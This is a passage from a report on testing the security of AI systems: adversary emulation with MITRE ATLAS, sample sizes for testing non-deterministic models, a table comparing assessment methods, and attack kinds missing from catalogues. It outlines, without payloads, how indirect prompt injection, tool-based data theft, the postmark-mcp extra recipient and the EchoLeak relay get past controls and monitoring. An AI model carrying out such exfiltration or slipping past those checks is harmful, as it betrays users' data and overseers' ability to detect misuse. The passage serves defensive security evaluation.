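Conventional security teams call one version of this adversary emulation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes it as imitating the techniques of particular attackers to verify that defenders can detect and limit them at each stage. For an AI system, a team could proceed as follows:

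1. Choose techniques from MITRE ATLAS that fit the system. For an email assistant, these might include indirect prompt injection and theft of data through a tool.
2. Write down which control should block each technique, which should raise an alert, and where the evidence should appear.
3. Run each technique several times in a test environment that has the same controls as the live system but only invented data.
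4. Record which attempts the controls blocked, which raised an alert and which left no trace.
5. Fix the failures and run the same tests again.

Writing down the expected results before a test makes it harder to explain away a failure. Recording whether an attack that triggered no alert left evidence also helps, because the fix depends on it. In the postmark-mcp attack, the extra recipient was in the delivery log all along, so the fix is a new alert rule. An attack that leaves no trace requires new telemetry.

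In a small published test, ReversingLabs ran Picklescan on a deliberately damaged file. The scanner missed the suspicious function but returned an error message that could have triggered an alert. Trail of Bits' test file on Hugging Face produced no warning.

Both tests covered a single control. Public exercises that follow an attack through a whole AI system and record all three outcomes seem to be rare, perhaps because the results would also help attackers. Developers more often publish an attack success rate, as Anthropic did for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. Customers can use that rate to judge the model, but not to tell whether their own monitoring would notice a successful attack.

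The number of attempts matters because a language model can respond differently to the same input. A control that fails 14 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of blocking all 20 attempts in a test, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 300 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

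Teams also have to repeat the tests as attackers' methods and their own systems change. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) proposes using a language model to turn reports of real attacks into tests of conventional systems. It argues that full automation has to include designing the scenario, carrying out the attack and recovering from errors, because a person has to step in if any of these is missing. Ready-made tests can reduce the work, but Rahi and colleagues found them for only 43 per cent of the 42 techniques they considered most urgent, and those were conventional techniques.

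### How the methods compare

The table includes the two methods from the previous sections, mapping threats to a catalogue and comparing catalogues.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping threats to controls | Specialists' time | Two teams may choose different controls | Whether a listed control works |
| Comparing catalogues | Fairly low | Depends on the assessor | Measures missing from both |
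| Line-by-line audit | High; nine people for three documents | High agreement within one team | Subjects the document omits |
| Policy check by a model | Low, after experts have checked a sample | Varies with the model and the organisation | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Counting data sources | Low | High | Whether anyone collects or reads the records |
| Testing by attack | High, and continuing | Needs many attempts | Techniques nobody tried |

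Cheap methods help a company decide where to spend money on expensive ones. For example, it might use a model to find policies that omit agents, and then test only the agents that can make payments or send email.

### Attacks that are not on the list

Tests based on ATLAS can miss attacks that researchers already know about. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) identifies five kinds that were absent from ATLAS at the time:

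- attribute inference, or working out an unknown detail of a person's record
- property inference, or learning general facts about the training data
- prompt stealing, or reconstructing someone's prompt
- adversarial fine-tuning, or further training that makes a model misbehave
- Rowhammer, a hardware attack that changes data in a computer's memory

MITRE updates ATLAS, so it may since have added some of these. A team can also combine several lists. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compared ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists and industry frameworks on seven points. It rated ATLAS as covering AI security but not multi-agent systems or models that handle images and sound as well as text. Cisco's own framework, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, was the only one to get a "yes" on every point. But the seven points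 closely follow the principles on which Cisco designed its framework, and Cisco sells security products, so the comparison is more useful for finding possible omissions than for ranking the frameworks.

No list contains an attack that nobody has thought of, but two teams working separately can estimate how many findable gaps they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's gaps, so it probably found about half of all gaps, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The estimate assumes that all gaps are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true number is probably higher.

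Testers can also work towards a goal instead of following a list. A company could ask them to send a confidential document to an outside address by any means. They might find a route that no catalogue describes, like the one in EchoLeak, where an approved Microsoft service acted as a relay. Such a test is harder to repeat because the result depends on the testers' skill and imagination.

A third option is to assume that an attacker already controls the model. Testers replace the model's output with harmful tool calls, such as a request to send thirty invoices to a stranger, and check whether the surrounding software blocks and records them. The test does not depend on how the attacker took control, so it is relevant even to unknown methods of attack. But it covers only harm done through actions, and would not reveal a poisoned model that gives wrong answers or a rival who copies the model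 through ordinary questions.
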